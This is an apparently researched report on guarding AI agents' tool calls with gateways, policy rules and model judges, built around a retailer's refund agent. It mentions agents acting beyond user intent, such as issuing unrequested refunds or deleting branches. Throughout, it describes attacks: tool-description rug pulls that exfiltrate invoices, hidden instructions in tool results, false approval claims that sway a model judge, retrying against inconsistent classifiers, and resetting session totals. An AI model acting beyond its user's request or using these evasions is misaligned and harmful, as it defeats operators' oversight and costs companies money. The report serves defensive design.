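Even a careful review covers only the version of a tool that the reviewer read. Microsoft's team gives the example of a finance department that approves an outside service for its agent to use when checking suppliers' bank details. Later, a developer at the service changes the tool's description, but not its name, adding an instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. If nothing triggers a new review, the next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary to the service. The tool is approved, the analyst is allowed to read the invoices, and the destination is on the allowlist, so a gateway that checks only those facts would let the call through.

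Invariant Labs calls such a change a rug pull and recommends pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and refusing anything that doesn't match. Microsoft's toolkit computes separate fingerprints for the description and the schema, and its scanner reports which of them changed. Gateways don't necessarily pin definitions by default. Zuplo's gateway has a "Passthrough" mode that mirrors the tool server's current list, so a new tool reaches agents as soon as the supplier adds it. In "Curate" mode, an administrator picks the tools, which keeps new ones out, but picking a tool by name doesn't by itself freeze its description.

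Pinning is difficult because honest suppliers change their tools all the time, and asking people to approve every edit would soon tire them, just as approving every call does. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or network address, and among those, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes to the tools themselves. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but moved to a different host. Most of those moves were probably routine, but a fingerprint of the tool's definition wouldn't reveal them, so Kraishan recommends pinning the host as well.

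### Accepting an update only if it adds no power

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a rule that ignores harmless updates and stops those that let a tool do more. The paper's main example is Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added an optional field, `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. The same text can do different things in different shells, so a policy that listed safe commands for one shell no longer controlled what would run.

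The refund tool could change in the same way. Suppose its supplier adds an optional field called `payout_account`. The rule `amount < 500` still limits the refund's size, but an agent that has read a malicious message can now send $450 to a stranger.

Developers usually ask whether an update is backward compatible, meaning that every old call still works. Let [*S*] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [*S′*] the set that the new one accepts. An update is compatible if

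[*S*] ⊆ [*S′*]

SchemaCaps tests for something close to the reverse. Let *K* be the set of arguments that could give the tool more power, and let π<sub>K</sub> pick out the values of those arguments in each call, using the default value where the caller leaves one out. An update adds no power if

π<sub>K</sub>[*S′*] ⊆ π<sub>K</sub>[*S*]

The old refund schema allowed only one value for `payout_account`, "absent", and the new one also allows any string. The update is compatible because old calls still work, but it fails the SchemaCaps test because it allows new values, so the user has to approve it. If the supplier instead lowered the maximum amount from $1,000 to $500, some old calls would fail, but the change would pass the test without the user's approval because it wouldn't let the agent do anything new.

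By default, *K* contains every argument. To get fewer questions, a company can mark some arguments as harmless, such as the number of search results to return. Ameur and colleagues also tried to identify risky arguments from their names, but a quarter of those they flagged were harmless, and they missed at least 40% of the risky ones.

SchemaCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and a local tool server. When the tool list changes, the proxy goes through these steps:

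1. If the server's identity has changed, it suspends all of that server's tools.
2. If a tool has dropped its read-only label, or now carries a label for riskier behavior, it suspends that tool.
3. If the input schema is the same as before, it accepts the update, even if the description has changed.
4. Otherwise it compares the old and new values of each argument. It suspends the tool if any argument accepts something new, or if it can't work out the answer.

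The agent can't see or call a suspended tool until the user approves it. Because of the third step, SchemaCaps doesn't protect against poisoned descriptions, so a company would still need to scan or pin tool descriptions.

To see how common such updates are, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 tool servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the next. They found 1,197 changes to the input schemas of existing tools. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those let an argument take new values or allowed fields that the schema doesn't declare. Many of those 412 are harmless. After labeling the arguments by hand, the researchers counted at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument that controls what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. The risky changes were concentrated in a few servers, and the sample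 was mostly popular ones, so the figures don't give a rate for MCP servers in general.

The next table shows how often each rule would have asked for approval of a change to an existing tool over those 21 months.

| Rule | When it asks | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Any change, including to the description | 2,004 |
| Pin the input schema | Any change to the schema | 1,197 |
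| SchemaCaps | The tool may have gained power | 645 |
| Check compatibility | Old calls may fail | 617 |

SchemaCaps prompts the user only 28 more times than the compatibility check, but largely about different changes. It stops all 412 widening changes, which the compatibility check silently accepts. Each rule would also have prompted the user about the 907 new tools. The researchers didn't test how many of the 645 prompts a user would consider worthwhile, and they concede that this many could still lead people to approve without reading. A shared gateway might help, because one administrator could answer for every agent behind it.

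Comparing two schemas reliably is hard. In a test with 600 artificial changes, 330 of which gave the tool more power, the first version of the rule silently accepted 27 that it should have stopped. A corrected version accepted no such changes, but it also required confirmation for 123 of the 270 harmless ones.

The first version took a median of 22 milliseconds to decide on a changed tool. One decision in a hundred took 2.6 seconds or more, and the slowest took 10.5 seconds. The correction may add to these times. The proxy decides once per change, but it holds up the agent's calls while it does so. A ten-second pause would be a nuisance on a gateway that serves a whole company, so the comparison should run in the background while agents keep using the approved version. Ordinary calls took an extra 0.47 milliseconds, including the time to check the arguments against the approved schema.

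None of this is standard yet. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients, software kits and scanners in September 2026 and found none that asks for new approval when a tool's schema widens, though they couldn't determine what Cursor and Claude Desktop do. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, ties approvals to the tool's name, so an approval still applies after the schema widens. SchemaCaps is a prototype that handles one local server at a time, and its evaluation used a scripted agent instead of a live model.

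A supplier can also change what a tool does without changing its definition. Of the 82 tampered tool servers in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, 52 returned the same tool list as the untampered version. Some read password files during a legitimate call, and others put malicious instructions in their replies. Filtering, scanning, pinning and SchemaCaps would all allow these servers. A gateway can screen the replies, but if a refund server secretly keeps a copy of every request for somebody else, the traffic through the gateway looks the same as before.

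## Checks made by a model at run time

A rule in Cedar or CEL compares fields in a tool call with preset values, so it can stop a $750 refund that is over a preset limit. But if a customer asks where a parcel is and the agent proposes a $450 refund, the rule lets the refund through, because nothing in the call shows what the customer wanted. Some products therefore add a check in which a language model or a smaller classifier reads the text and judges it. Google's semantic governance uses a language model to apply rules that a company writes for itself in English. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor look for general problems such as threats, leaked passwords and attempts to manipulate the agent.

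### A refund under Google's semantic governance

An administrator writes a natural-language constraint of up to 5,000 characters and applies it to one tool or to all of an agent's tools. The retailer might write, "Allow refunds only below $500, and only if the customer has described a fault." According to Google Cloud, a model interprets this sentence each time the agent proposes a call. Some other products instead translate such constraints into a policy language before deployment.

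Suppose a customer writes that a $450 coffee machine arrived broken. The check then works like this:

1. The harness sends the customer's message and the list of tools to the agent's model, through the gateway.
2. The model replies with a proposed call to `process_refund` for $450. The gateway intercepts this reply before the harness receives it.
3. The gateway uses the agent's identity to find the constraints that apply. It sends them to the policy engine with the proposed call and the conversation.
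4. A model in the engine judges whether the call fits what the customer asked for and whether it complies with the constraints.
5. If the call passes both tests, the reply continues to the harness, which carries out the refund. If it fails either one, the engine replaces the proposed call with a denial message.

The test of the user's intent is on by default, even for an agent with no constraints. In one of Google's examples, a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email, which the engine would reject. In a harder example, the user tells the agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can", and an email from a stranger tells it to forward all incoming mail. This is plainly an attack, and Google presents it as one the engine should stop, but the user's request is so vague that the verdict depends on how broadly the model interprets it.

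Administrators can turn off the intent test, but the setting applies to every request sent to the engine through the same extension. A retailer that wanted the test for its refund agent but not for its nightly stock job would first have to separate the traffic from the two.

Each verdict comes with a written rationale. After a denial, the agent receives the rationale and can explain the refusal to the customer. The explanation might also show a dishonest customer which rule to work around, so a company can replace the rationale with its own message. The engine judges only tool calls, not the conversation. If an agent promised a customer $5,000 in the chat, the engine would act only when the agent tried to pay it.

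### The gateway intercepts the model's reply

Semantic governance operates on the connection between the agent and its model, not the one between the agent and the refund server. Google Cloud elsewhere describes it as governing traffic between agents and tools, which is misleading about where the check happens. The setup instructions in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* are clearer. The gateway consults the engine only when the address of a request contains one of these strings:

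| String in the address | Model service |
|---|---|
| `:generateContent` | Gemini |
| `/v1/messages` | Anthropic |
| `:rawPredict` | Claude models on Google Cloud |
| `/chat/completions` | OpenAI's Chat Completions, Mistral, and servers that use the same format |

In this position, the engine can read the whole conversation, whereas a check on the refund call alone might receive only `{"amount": 450}`. The engine can also check calls to functions inside the agent's own program, which a gateway can't check because they produce no network traffic.

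The engine approves a proposed call, and the harness then makes it. If a bug in the harness turned an approved $450 into $4,500, semantic governance wouldn't detect the change. Harness code that issued refunds without calling the model would never trigger the check. Google's access rules would still apply to the outgoing call, but they wouldn't catch the larger amount.

The list of addresses is another weak point. If a developer switches the agent to a model service whose address isn't on the list, the gateway never contacts the engine, so there is no verdict, and setting `failOpen` to "false", as Google's sample does, doesn't help. The only sign is that the engine's extension is missing from the entry in the gateway's request log.

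The engine also can't judge streamed replies, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Google says the result is "no verdict or an error" and tells developers to turn streaming off, which means users have to wait for the complete reply. Google doesn't say whether a proposed refund goes through when there is no verdict, so a retailer should test this before relying on the check.

### The cost of a decision

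Google's documentation includes a log entry for a check that approved a refund. The check used 1,859 tokens, 1,816 of them for input. The engine's rationale was that the refund matched the user's request and the order ID had a permitted length. A regular expression could have checked the length with almost no computation.

Google doesn't name the model that makes these decisions, so the price is uncertain. At the introductory rates that Google Cloud lists for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1,859 tokens would cost about 0.15 cents. If Snap used the engine to judge the 1.6 million calls that people and Casper make each week, it would pay about $2,400 a week at those rates, or twice that when the standard rates begin in January 2027. Long conversations would cost more, because the engine reads the history as well as the proposed call.

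Google doesn't give a typical delay either, but customers can measure it by tracing each request. A language model usually takes at least half a second to respond, so this check probably takes hundreds of times longer than applying a fixed rule.

### What the judge takes on trust

An example that Google Cloud presents as a success shows the main danger of judging by conversation. A company's constraint forbids its agent to start a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. When a user asks for a campaign, the engine refuses because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval.

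If the retailer's constraint permits larger refunds "with a manager's approval", anyone who can write to the agent may be able to supply that approval by falsely claiming to be the manager. The approval should come from a record that the manager controls.

The judge may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. Google recommends a constraint that blocks certain account credits if the order is less than five days old, but the credit tool in the example has no field for the order date. The engine can apply the rule only if the date appears in the conversation, for instance because the agent looked up the order earlier.

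### Guardrail scores in Cedar

Amazon uses a model for part of the decision and leaves the rest to Cedar. Since June 2026, a rule can send a field from a tool call to Bedrock Guardrails, which returns a score between 0 and 1, and compare the score with a threshold. Suppose the refund tool has a `note` field for a message to the customer. The retailer could block hateful notes with this rule, adapted from a hands-on test by Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*:

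```cedar
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/refund-gateway"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["HATE"], [context.input.note])
    ["HATE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The call still needs a permit, and any forbid overrides that permit. Guardrails can score harmful content, attempts to manipulate a model, and sensitive information such as passwords. They can't assess whether a customer deserves a refund, because they cover only the categories AWS has set.

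The `confidenceScore` for harmful content measures the content's severity, not the model's certainty, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), a copy of an AWS post. A high threshold therefore lets mild insults through even when the model classifies them with complete certainty. For sensitive information, the score does measure certainty.

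Scores for sensitive information are always multiples of 0.2, and so are the sample scores for other categories in AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*. If all scores work this way, many adjustments to a threshold have no effect. For example, AWS lowers a threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 in its instructions for log-only mode, but both thresholds would block scores of 0.8 and 1.0 and allow 0.6.

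The same text can also get different scores. When Jinno sent the same Japanese threat to a model through the gateway four times, the rule blocked it three times. Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why retries matter. If each attempt had an independent 75% chance of being stopped, an agent that tried three times would get through at least once with probability

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

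A fixed limit on the amount would give the same answer all three times.

Guardrail rules have to name the action they cover, and AWS rejected Jinno's attempt to cover every action with one rule. Jinno's setup also had a permit that allowed everything, so a newly added tool would work immediately without screening. Permits for individual tools prevent new tools from being allowed automatically. In another test, the gateway couldn't find the field that a rule needed and refused all requests to the target. That suggests guardrail rules fail closed when data is missing, though it doesn't show what happens during an outage.

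### Screening what tools send back

A harmless call can return harmful text, such as a product description in which a seller has hidden instructions to refund every order. Amazon's Cedar rules have a third effect, `suppressOutput`, that can withhold the result of a call the policies allowed, but it can't undo the call. If a rule suppressed the confirmation of a refund, the customer would still get the money, and an agent that saw only an error might issue the refund again.

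Jinno used `suppressOutput` to withhold an agent's reply that contained an email address. The gateway has to read the whole reply before passing it on, which disrupted streaming. In one setup, nothing arrived for about ten seconds and then all the text came at once, while in two others the gateway returned errors. Deleting the rule didn't fix the problem, but putting the policy engine in log-only mode or replacing it did.

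On Google's gateway, Model Armor does this screening. It checks for sensitive data, malicious links, several kinds of harmful content and attempts to manipulate the model. Administrators set the minimum confidence level for flagging something. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* suggests starting with the middle level for manipulation attempts and the highest level for hate speech and harassment.

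Model Armor checks each message on its own, so it could miss an instruction that an attacker splits between two results. It doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64, though many language models can. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, it doesn't screen PDFs or other files on the gateway either. To catch hidden instructions in an invoice that a customer attached to a refund request, the retailer would have to send the file to Model Armor separately.

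It is much cheaper than semantic governance. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists two million free tokens a month and $0.10 per million after that, about an eighth of the illustrative cost above for the same number of tokens.

### Detectors tested on tool results

Neither AWS nor Google gives measured error rates in its documentation for these products. Google describes the risk of false alarms as "very low", "moderate" or "high", depending on the setting. AWS tells customers to score their own traffic and compare the results with examples they have labeled.

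Independent tests of similar detectors show why a customer should do this. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors and two language models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and travel, BIPIA contains attacks in emails, tables and code, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. For τ-bench, Liu replayed the benchmark's correct tool calls to collect harmless results, then added attacks to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write.

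The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its harmless results. For the last three columns, Liu adjusted the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts caused a false alarm.

| Detector | Harmless τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
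|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 5.4% | 9.6% | 78.3% | 55.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on more than a thousand complete BIPIA examples. On AgentDojo, it gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible attack score. A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent benchmark was a fairly good guide to its false-alarm rate on the other, but the same was not true of its catch rate. A retailer comparing detectors can therefore learn something from published false-alarm rates, but needs to test them on its own tool results to find out what they will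 catch.

All the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably evade it more often. The two language models were small and compressed, and a stronger judge might catch more attacks.

### Models that judge tool calls

The closest published figures for a model that judges tool calls against the user's wishes come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Its auto mode sends tool calls to a classifier inside the product instead of at a gateway. Anthropic built the classifier to catch actions that go beyond what the user intended, such as deleting remote code branches because of a misunderstood instruction. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode was now the default for most subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

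gu-log (2026) summarizes Anthropic's tests from March, and Hyrax reports another from August. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the user's instructions were often ambiguous about what the agent could do.

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| March, 10,000 real tool calls | 0.4% | Not measured |
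| March, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Not measured | 17% |
| March, 1,000 artificial data leaks | Not measured | 5.7% |
| August, 1,053 dangerous commands | Not reported | 11% |
| Outside test, 253 actions | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The outside test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and deliberately difficult scenarios, so the 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. Some of the dangerous actions also never reached the classifier, but it missed 70.3% of those that did. Ambiguity is common in customer service, where someone may complain about a product without asking for a refund.

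Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would block about 6,400 legitimate calls a week at a company that makes 1.6 million. In Anthropic's March figures, the first stage of its classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the actions that went too far. The second stage lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

The alternative to a model's check is often a tired person, who also makes errors. In the August test, human testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands and became less careful as a session went on.

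A judge can also be influenced by the text it reads. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that many models trained to detect unsafe tool calls performed much worse when the conversation contained an injected instruction. Some then flagged harmless calls too, which would let an attacker disrupt the refund agent without getting a bad refund approved. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the results of tool calls, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly. The classifier also can't use facts from those results, such as the date of an order. Google's engine receives the conversation history, but Google doesn't explain whether it removes tool results first.

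### Combining fixed rules and model judges

The retailer could give both kinds of check the same $500 limit and still get different decisions:

| Proposed refund | Fixed rule | Model judge with an intent test |
|---|---|---|
| $450, and the customer asked for it | Allow | Probably allow |
| $450, but the customer only asked where a parcel was | Allow | Probably deny |
| $4,500, and a hidden instruction claims that the limit has changed | Deny | Probably deny, unless the instruction sways the judge |

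A fixed rule is more reliable than a model's check only for the condition it tests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that its own rules give consistent answers but may still be wrong or incomplete. A typing error in a limit, for example, produces the same wrong decision every time, though this consistency makes the mistake easier to find and correct. An auditor can also read the rule without predicting how a model will interpret it.

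Google's advice on writing constraints also favors fixed rules for simple limits. It recommends exact amounts and the names of the tool's own fields, because models handle "$50" better than "reasonable". Cedar could often enforce a constraint that closely follows this advice for less money. The model is most useful for the part that Cedar can't express, such as whether the customer described a fault.

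Some research supports combining a model's judgment with checks made by programs or formal rules. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judged 252 cases, first by itself and then with small programs it could run to check particular facts. It caught over 98% of the unsafe cases either way, but with the programs its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, rose by 11.7 percentage points. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses a model to look for violations that its formal rules don't cover, but warns that the model can overlook evidence that the rules check.

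It is safest to let a model refuse calls but never approve one that a fixed rule would refuse. Amazon's customers can do this by putting the $500 limit in a permit policy and the guardrail score in a forbid policy. If the guardrail misses something, the refund still can't reach $500. On Google Cloud, semantic governance can't override the access rules, but those rules can't check the refund amount. Unless the retailer connects its own engine or puts the limit in the refund tool, a language model has to check whether each refund is under $500.

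## Rules that depend on earlier calls

Suppose a dishonest customer persuades the retailer's agent to issue five refunds of $400. Each is below the $500 limit, so a rule that checks each call separately allows all five, and the retailer loses $2,000. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same problem in a case where an agent overspends its budget by placing a series of orders, each below the approval threshold.

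Some combinations of calls do harm without involving money. A company may let an agent read customer files and send email, but it probably doesn't want the agent to read a file and then email somebody outside the company. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack login token, which is safe to use for posting a meeting summary until the agent reads a confidential document.

### A running total in the request

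Standard Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, but it can still enforce a limit on a total if another component stores the history and adds the relevant fact to each request. Let *S* be the amount already refunded that day, *a* the new refund and *L* the daily limit. The engine should deny the refund if

*S* + *a* > *L*

With a limit of $1,000, the fifth refund fails because 1,600 + 400 = 2,000. If the rule had been in force all day, the third refund would already have failed, because 800 + 400 = 1,200. In Cedar, the rule could be a permit for the refund tool with this condition:

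```cedar
when {
  context.input has refundedToday &&
  context.input.refundedToday + context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

The engine only does the addition. Another program has to keep `refundedToday` correct. Agents can send several calls at once, which makes this harder. If the total is $600 and two $400 refunds arrive together, a program that reads the total for both before updating it will let both through. The program needs to check and update the total in a single step.

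Retries can make the running total wrong. If the payment system pays a $400 refund but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again. A program that counts attempts might then record $800, while one that counts only confirmed refunds might miss the $400 already paid. Counting attempts is safer for a spending limit because its errors block some legitimate refunds rather than allow too many. If the retailer has two gateways with separate totals, an agent can refund $1,000 through each, so the gateways need to share one total.

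### Lambda interceptors

AWS customers can supply the history of earlier calls with interceptors, which are Lambda functions that the gateway runs before and after a tool call. According to AWS's *Types of interceptors*, a request interceptor receives the message body, and the headers if the customer turns that on. It can change the request or answer it directly, in which case the tool never receives the call. A response interceptor also receives the tool's reply and can change it.

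AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the request interceptor runs before Cedar, so it can add facts for Cedar to test. In the example given, the interceptor looks up a user's location and writes it into the tool's arguments. A Cedar rule then uses the location to stop users in the EU from reading individual insurance claims. A refund interceptor could fill in `refundedToday` the same way.

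AWS wrote its location rule as a forbid that matches only if the `geography` field is present and equals "EU". If the interceptor stops running, the field is missing, the forbid doesn't match, and EU users can read the claims. This can easily happen by accident. mgbec reports in *Everything is Under Control* that AWS's command for updating a gateway replaces all of its settings, so an update that leaves out the interceptor removes it. mgbec lost interceptors this way several times.

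The refund rule above is a permit, so a missing total leads to a denial. But the rule can only use fields in the tool's schema, so the refund tool has to list `refundedToday` as an argument. The model may then set it to 0. The interceptor should always overwrite the model's value. If someone has removed the interceptor, the false value will reach Cedar.

mgbec's own interceptor enforces an hourly quota of calls, using counts stored in a database. Administrators get 100 calls, engineers 50 and marketing staff 20. mgbec describes the interceptor as running after Cedar, the reverse of AWS's order. The order affects the count, because an interceptor that updates a total before Cedar decides will also count refunds that Cedar then denies, and other code has to subtract them again.

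Interceptors are also slower and harder to change than Cedar rules. AWS says a Cedar evaluation takes under a millisecond, while an interceptor adds the time to run its code and sometimes to start a new copy of the function. An administrator can change a Cedar rule with one command, but changing an interceptor requires deploying new code. Developers also have to write the interceptor's logging themselves.

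### History kept by the policy engine

In August 2026, AWS introduced temporal policies, which remove the need for much of this code. The policy engine records the calls in a session, and rules written in Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, can refer to them. This version of the $1,000 limit is adapted from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
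  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/refund-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: dollars
        } && tp(moment)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 1000
};
```

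The rule adds up the refund requests from the last 24 hours, including the current one. The variable `moment` is the time of each request, so two $400 refunds don't count as one. As in Cedar, a refund also needs a permit.

The word `request` matters because the engine also records a `response` when a tool succeeds and an `error` when a call fails or a policy denies it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, all three pass, because none has finished when the engine checks the others. If it adds up requests, the third fails. But when a rule counts requests, a refund the tool failed to pay still uses up part of the limit.

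Single-use approvals have the same problem, but changing one word in the rule doesn't fix it. AWS publishes a rule that permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the last approval. Two transfers sent together would both pass, because neither has completed. If the rule counted requests instead, the current request would itself use up the approval, and the rule would block every transfer. A retailer that wants a manager to approve each large refund should have the refund service mark the approval as used.

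Temporal policies can also connect one call's result to a later call's arguments. A rule could allow refunds only for order numbers that an earlier lookup returned, so an agent could not issue a refund for a number it made up. Another AWS example blocks messages to outside systems for the rest of a session once an agent has read a patient's chart. The retailer could similarly block email after an agent reads a customer file, but that would also block a confirmation to the customer, because the rule checks only whether the agent has read a file, not what the email contains.

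Rules that depend on earlier calls are easy to get wrong, as AWS's sample code shows. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets a $60,000 cap on a banking agent's trades, but the sample adds up a field from price lookups instead of trades. The cap is also one of five separate permits for trading, and any one is enough, so a trade over the cap would pass if the agent had looked up a price in the last 30 seconds. A cap should be a forbid rule, as it is in AWS's documentation. Another rule in the sample is supposed to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from an advisor, but as written it permits trading only after that time.

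### What counts as one session

The total covers one session, and the application decides where a session begins and ends by sending an ID with each request. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation. Five conversations with one $400 refund each would then still cost $2,000. A fixed ID for each employee would make the total cover all of that employee's conversations. But the gateway also ties each session to the caller's identity, so if five employees each refund the same customer, the refunds go into five separate totals. The refund service is a better place for a per-customer limit.

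A caller who controls the session ID can reset the total by choosing a new one, and AWS warns against relying on session limits to stop such a caller. In its launch post, AWS promises limits that hold "no matter how an agent behaves", which is true only if code the agent can't influence chooses the ID. On AWS's hosted runtime, a signed token carries the ID after the first request, so the agent can't alter it.

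A request can carry its session history from one gateway to another only within one AWS account and region. Every condition on an earlier call must still refer to the current gateway, so refunds through a second gateway apparently count toward a separate total. Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends every open session on the engine, which resets all the totals to zero.

AWS allows 25 temporal policies per engine and a window of at most 24 hours, so they can't enforce a monthly limit. AWS doesn't charge extra for these policies. InfoQ notes that evaluation can slow down as the history grows, and that Cedar's tools for proving facts about a set of rules don't work on temporal conditions. AWS lets customers measure the delay but gives no typical figure. The engine handles only one authorization request per session at a time, so a session that covers all of an employee's work could hold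 up parallel calls.

AWS intends the open-source version of Dogwood only for testing. To use it in production without AWS, a company would need to build a reliable event store around the language, with trusted timestamps and strict separation between customers' histories.

Ordinary rate limits are simpler and don't depend on the session ID. AWS added them to its gateway at the same time, limiting each user's requests, model tokens and connection time. They apply per second or per minute, so they can stop an agent that retries a failed call hundreds of times. But they count calls without adding up amounts, so five refunds spread over five minutes would pass almost any of them.

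### agentgateway with Microsoft's toolkit

Since version 1.3, agentgateway has been able to send a tool call to an outside policy server before the call runs, and then send the result for a second check. The server can pass, reject or change either one. In Posta's demonstration, the server uses Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which can issue a warning, request human approval, or make changes such as removing personal data from a result. By default, agentgateway rejects the call if the server doesn't respond.

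The toolkit can therefore check both calls and results, but something still has to store them. Posta lists a history of earlier calls among the things the toolkit adds to an engine such as Open Policy Agent. According to Microsoft's description of the Agent Control Specification, the toolkit's new policy layer, however, each check is independent, and the program that requests it has to supply any earlier calls, approvals and data labels that the rules need. To enforce the $1,000 limit this way, the retailer would have to keep the total in the policy server.

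### Autonomous Action Runtime Management

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out the requirements that Posta's design follows. AARM is a specification that works with any policy language that can test both a call and its history. Vanta has since donated it to an industry association, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* page describes the working group that now develops it.

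An AARM system keeps the user's original request, the agent's earlier calls and a record of how sensitive the data was. With this context, a rule can deny an email to an outside address after the agent has read personal data. If the sensitivity of some data is unknown, the system has to assign it the highest level, so the rules could block much ordinary work at a company that hasn't labeled its data.

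AARM requires five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to a refund |
|---|---|
| Allow | It goes ahead unchanged |
| Deny | It never reaches the refund service |
| Modify | It goes ahead with different arguments, such as a lower amount |
| Step up | It waits for a person's approval |
| Defer | It waits because information is missing or contradictory |

A deferred call is denied by default if nobody resolves it in time, and any call that needs its result has to wait too.

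Context can also turn a denial into an approval. In Errico's example, an agent that normally can't delete records is allowed to because the user asked it to "clean up my test data". This is riskier than using context only to refuse calls, because a false statement in the conversation could get a call approved, as in Google's marketing example. AARM lets a company require a person to confirm such calls, which would be sensible for refunds.

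The specification also recommends measuring how far each call has moved from the original request. A model converts the request *r*₀ and the call *a*ₙ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the system calculates

*d* = 1 − cosine(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ))

The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In Errico's illustration, an email that sends customer data to a partner scores 0.72 when the user had asked for a sales summary. AARM sets no threshold, so each company has to find its own. The measure wouldn't catch the five refunds, because the fifth is just as close to "refund my order" as the first. The measure works at a gateway only if the harness passes on the user's original request.

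Finally, AARM requires a signed record of each call, with the context, the identities involved, the decision and the result. An auditor can check the signature to confirm that nobody has changed the record. Errico also recommends cryptographically linking the entries in the session history to make later changes detectable.

There is little evidence yet on how well these additions work. Errico's paper reports no experiments, so it gives no rate of attacks caught or legitimate calls blocked. Errico estimates that fixed rules take less than a millisecond and that comparing meanings adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but leaves measurement to later work. In August 2026, the gateway vendor Airia (2026) announced that its product conformed to AARM. The specification's tests check that features work, for example that a denied call doesn't run and leaves a record. A product could pass them and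 still flag many legitimate refunds as departures from the user's request.

A running total is much easier to test. The retailer can send three $400 refunds one after another, then three at once in a new session, and check that only two succeed each time.

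## Who writes the rules and how they are tested

Setting a daily refund limit of $1,000 is a business decision, but someone has to write the limit in a form that a policy engine can test. The manager who chose the figure may not read Cedar, and a developer who does may not know whether the limit should include store credit. Products are designed for different authors, and that choice affects who can loosen a rule without anyone else's agreement.

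### The people who might write a rule

| Author | Knows best | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security administrator | Company-wide limits and staff roles | How each tool interprets its fields |
| Agent developer | How the agent uses its tools | The legal or commercial reason for a limit |
| Tool owner | The damage a call can do | What other teams' agents need |
| Business staff | The exceptions customers ask for | The skill to check a rule in Cedar |
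| Outside vendor | The tool, and published attacks on it | The customer's own limits |

AWS presents its policy service as a tool for security, compliance and operations teams. Administrators also control Google's access rules and Foundry's API Management rules. When an administrator lowers a refund limit, the agent's developers may learn of the change only when refunds start to fail.

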